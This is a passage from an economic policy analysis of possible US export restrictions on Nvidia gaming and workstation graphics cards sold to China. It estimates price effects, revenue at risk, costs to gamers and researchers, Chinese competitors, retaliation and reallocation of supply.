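The premium of about 70% that Chinese buyers paid for the RTX 4090 in late 2023 overstates the effect of the rule. Chinese shop prices normally include 13% value-added tax, while American list prices exclude sales tax. Adding 13% to the launch price reduces the premium to roughly 50%. Some of that may have existed before October, since cards often sell above their launch price. But the extra stock probably kept Chinese prices from rising further for a while.

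The effect on other countries is even less certain. Cards rushed to China that autumn were not available elsewhere, which should have raised prices in other countries, but this is hard to separate from ordinary demand before Christmas. After the deadline, Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere, so the effect should have reversed.

The RTX 5090 D shows how a restriction affects suppliers further up the chain. In May 2025 Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping the card to its board partners, and they and their distributors stopped selling it, although nobody had officially banned sales (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Reportedly Suspends RTX 5090D Shipments in China amid U.S. Export Curbs*, 2025). According to the Taiwanese site BenchLife, as quoted by a TechPowerUp forum user, one board partner told a maker of cooling modules to suspend its orders and stop preparing materials. BenchLife also gave the licensing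 threshold as 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which the card exceeds. The slower RTX 5090 D V2 went on sale in August, so the market had no new supply of either card for about three months.

A company that designs a product for one country has few other buyers for it if export rules change. The clearest measured example is Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 accelerator, of which it recovered only $180 million in the next quarter, according to NVIDIA (2026). A ban on China-specific gaming cards would probably cause a similar but smaller one-off loss, unless BIS let companies sell their existing stock.

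### How much revenue a wider ban would put at risk

Nvidia no longer reports its gaming revenue separately. Gaming was one of five lines in its accounts until January 2026, but the company then changed its reporting structure (Our World in Data, 2026). Gaming cards now fall under Edge Computing, along with workstations, robots and cars.

Based on the last comparable figures, Nvidia's gaming revenue is an estimated $17 billion to $24 billion a year. Gaming brought in $4.3 billion in the quarter ended October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. A year later, the Edge Computing segment, which includes gaming, brought in $8.2 billion, up 42%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The products in that segment must therefore have brought in about $5.8 billion in the earlier quarter, about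 three quarters of it from gaming. The low end of the range assumes that gaming revenue has not grown since then. The high end assumes that gaming's share of the segment has not changed, which would put its revenue at about $6.1 billion a quarter.

China's part of this revenue is harder to estimate. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia attributed $19.7 billion of its revenue in the year to January 2026, or 9%, to China and Hong Kong. But Nvidia now assigns sales to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, and for gaming cards that customer is often a board partner. The figure would therefore include chips in cards that Chinese companies such as Colorful sell abroad, and leave out chips in cards that Taiwanese companies sell in China. Accelerator sales to China have also nearly disappeared, which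 lowers the overall share, so China's share of gaming revenue is probably higher than 9%.

The table assumes that China accounts for 10%, 20% or 30% of gaming revenue. The last column assumes that cards with a TPP of at least 1,600 bring in half of it.

| China's share of gaming revenue | All gaming sales to China, per year | Sales above a limit of 1,600, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7–2.4 billion | $0.9–1.2 billion |
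| 20% | $3.4–4.9 billion | $1.7–2.4 billion |
| 30% | $5.2–7.3 billion | $2.6–3.7 billion |

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 2026, or $463 billion a year at that rate. The highest figure in the table is 1.6% of the annual figure, and the middle case with a limit of 1,600 is less than 0.6%. The true loss would be smaller, because Nvidia would slow some cards to meet the new limit and sell some chips elsewhere. The table leaves out board partners and shops, which earn the difference between the price of a chip and the price of a card. It also leaves out AMD, a much smaller company that is less able to absorb a loss.

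Workstation cards could matter more. If Nvidia delivers 700,000 RTX PRO 5500s to China by the end of 2027, as one large buyer expects, they will bring in about $8 billion. A rule that ended the exemption for cards not meant for data centres would also put that revenue at risk.

The sales also help pay for research. Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on research and development in the quarter ended July 2026, about 7% of its revenue. If that percentage stayed fixed, losing $2 billion in annual sales would reduce research spending by about $150 million a year, or 0.5%. But Nvidia would hardly need to cut research, because it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases in the quarter ended October 2026, about as much as it spends on research in a year.

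### What economists have estimated

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in February 2025, is the most relevant study of what controls have cost. Crosignani, Silva and their co-authors examined American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. The companies stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones. The companies' combined market value fell by $130 billion, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

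Affected suppliers lost an average of $857 million each, according to *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Together with the total loss, this average implies about 150 suppliers. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported that in the three years after the controls the suppliers formed no new relationships with customers in the United States or in other countries that the controls did not target. They also became more cautious about other Chinese customers, because those customers might pass the goods on.

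A fall in market value reflects the losses investors expect, which may differ from those the company later suffers. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a related paper about American mutual funds, found that the affected suppliers' share prices later recovered. Investors may have overreacted, but according to the abstract they may instead have demanded higher returns for holding riskier shares. The controls in the New York Fed study restricted sales to selected companies, whereas a ban on a type of card would affect every Chinese buyer. Among suppliers, the ban would mainly affect two American companies, which already have customers all over the world.

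*Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), modelled a much larger break with China. ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants export controls on chips kept to a minimum, and it took many of its figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby. It started with sales in 2024, when China bought $151.3 billion worth of chips and American companies supplied about half. It then removed some or all of the American sales and reduced research and jobs in proportion.

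| Share of sales to China lost | Lost US revenue in the first year | Lower research spending | Fewer US chip jobs | Gain for Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion | over 8,000 | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion | about 20,000 | $2.3 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion | over 40,000 | $4.5 billion |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion | over 80,000 | $9.1 billion |

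After five years of complete separation, ITIF expects the American share of the world chip market to be 38% instead of 48%.

These projections cover all kinds of chips and depend on strong assumptions. They assume that American companies find no other buyers for the chips, that research spending stays at about 18% of revenue, and that employment rises and falls with revenue at about 1,085 jobs per billion dollars. At Nvidia's current revenue, that ratio would give the company 500,000 employees, more than the 345,000 ITIF counts in the entire American chip industry in 2024. Applying the ratio to lost gaming sales would greatly exaggerate the number of jobs at risk.

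Demand has also exceeded the model's projections. ITIF expected that, without a break with China, all American chip companies together would have annual revenue of about $396 billion after five years. Nvidia's annual revenue alone is now higher than that, although it includes sales of complete systems and network equipment.

Evidence on innovation so far is more reassuring. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. The controls may still have done some harm, because the AI boom raised revenues at the same time and could have hidden a small effect, and patents appear years after the research behind them. But the study suggests that controls on gaming cards,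 which put much less revenue at risk than those on accelerators, would not noticeably slow American chip design.

### Gamers, designers and small laboratories

Chinese gamers already lose out because they can't lawfully buy a full RTX 5090, which is 30% to 68% faster than the RTX 5080 according to media reports cited by Asia Times. The two reduced versions have narrowed this gap for most games. A performance limit of 2,400 would do more harm. The fastest current Nvidia gaming card below that limit is the RTX 5070, and Nvidia couldn't get the RTX 5090 under it without also slowing the card in games.

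Designers need more from a card than most gamers do. A columnist quoted by Asia Times wrote that the RTX 5090 D V2 becomes unstable when handling large amounts of 3D imagery or running games at 8K resolution. Its smaller memory is a likely reason, because a scene that fits in 32 gigabytes may not fit in 24. Film studios and engineers who need more memory would have to use workstation cards, which a wider rule would probably also restrict.

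The $6,900 Puro-2B training run would have cost about $18,600 on rented H200s, according to the team's own price comparison. A well-funded university laboratory could pay this, but a student project might not be able to. Chinese researchers would also have to find H200s to rent, which several US rules now make difficult.

People in third countries would mainly face more paperwork and fewer sellers. License Exception ACA requires a written purchase order, which is little work for a pallet of expensive cards but much more of a nuisance for a small shop that orders a few $299 cards at a time.

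Some sellers might stop serving these countries. In comments on the 2022 controls, one commenter warned that firms without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" by refusing lawful trade. Another estimated that the rules affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which needed some kind of check. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand its rules, but it did simplify them. The New York Fed found that suppliers also avoided Chinese customers outside the controls, which suggests that the warning about over-compliance had some basis.

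### Chinese graphics cards and retaliation

A ban would give Chinese makers of graphics chips, such as Lisuan Technology and Moore Threads, a larger market with less competition. Their cards are still well behind Nvidia's, although it is unclear how far. Asia Times reported that the RTX 5080 was several times faster than the best available Chinese card, but also that Lisuan's new LX 7G100 was said to match the RTX 4080. These claims conflict, because the RTX 5080 is only moderately faster than the RTX 4080. The claim about Lisuan's card needs confirmation from independent tests in games.

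ITIF's model suggests that in a complete break with China, American companies would lose sales of logic chips, which include processors, and Chinese companies would pick up only 14% of those sales. The rest would go to companies elsewhere in proportion to their current market shares, assuming Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them. This division of sales doesn't fit gaming cards, because no company in Europe, Japan or South Korea makes a competitive one. Chinese makers could therefore gain a larger share, but many gamers would probably keep their old cards or buy smuggled ones.

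China's government can also punish American companies for following US rules. Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-K FY2025* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's annual report, describes preliminary findings against the company by Chinese antitrust regulators. The regulators object to Nvidia's compliance with US controls, which required it to sell weaker products in China, and they could fine the company or restrict its business. Nvidia can't satisfy both governments by redesigning its cards again. Retaliation can also affect companies that sell no graphics chips. In 2023, China banned the American memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and ITIF notes that Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips in China.

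China may have blocked imports of the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card that the United States allows. The ban reportedly began in May 2026, but three weeks later the card maker Colorful said that no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026). Colorful was showing a new version with an additional fan at Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan.

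Colorful should know whether it can still get chips, but it also has stock to sell and good reason to reassure customers. It probably designed the new version before May, so the version's appearance at the fair is weak evidence about later imports. Both accounts could be partly true. Customs might be stopping finished cards while Colorful assembles its own in China, or the company might be using chips that arrived before the block. If China has closed its market to the card, a US ban on it would not reduce Nvidia's sales any further.

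### Selling the chips elsewhere

Nvidia currently has too few chips, but estimates of lost sales assume it has spare ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* quoted Jensen Huang in early 2026 as expecting supply to be "very tight" for a couple of quarters. By autumn, the company had increased its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. American buyers were paying more than $7,000 for an RTX 5090, so board partners could easily have sold cards meant for China in other markets.

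Buyers outside China might benefit. If China takes a fifth of a card's supply and the maker redirects that share to other countries, those countries get 25% more cards. If buyers there spend the same total as before, the price falls by 20%. This assumes production continues without interruption, which depends on what BIS does about Chinese factories.

Nvidia could also use the factory capacity for more profitable products. In 2025 TweakTown relayed a rumour from a Chinese industry forum that accelerator production would take up capacity needed for the RTX 50 series. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same chip design as the RTX 5090, but Chinese companies ordered it at nearly six times the RTX 5090's launch price. Switching production from gaming chips to accelerators is harder, because accelerators need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. If shortages of those limit accelerator output, making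 fewer gaming chips would not increase it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires companies applying for an H200 licence to show that their exports will not reduce global production capacity. The government could use the same reasoning to object to gaming cards for China that take capacity from American customers. This economic argument for restricting exports applies whether or not Chinese AI companies use the cards.

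Supporters of a ban can also argue that the security gain justifies the cost even if the sales are lost for good. A rough comparison is the revenue given up for each H100's worth of AI computing that China does not get:

lost revenue = price per card × cards needed to match one H100 ÷ share of cards used for AI

About 6.7 RTX 5090 D V2 gaming cards match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed price of $2,000 each, banning the card would lose about $13,000 in revenue for each H100-equivalent kept out of AI work if every card sold in China goes to AI work, but $134,000 if only one in ten does. For the RTX PRO 5500, the loss would be about $38,000 if companies use nearly all of the cards for AI. Banning the gaming card would therefore lose more revenue for the same effect than banning the PRO 5500, unless more than about a third of the gaming cards went to AI work.

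These amounts would all be higher if Chinese companies replaced some of the lost computing power with domestic chips. They would be much lower as long as other buyers took the cards, but their demand depends on a shortage that could end well before BIS revised the rule.
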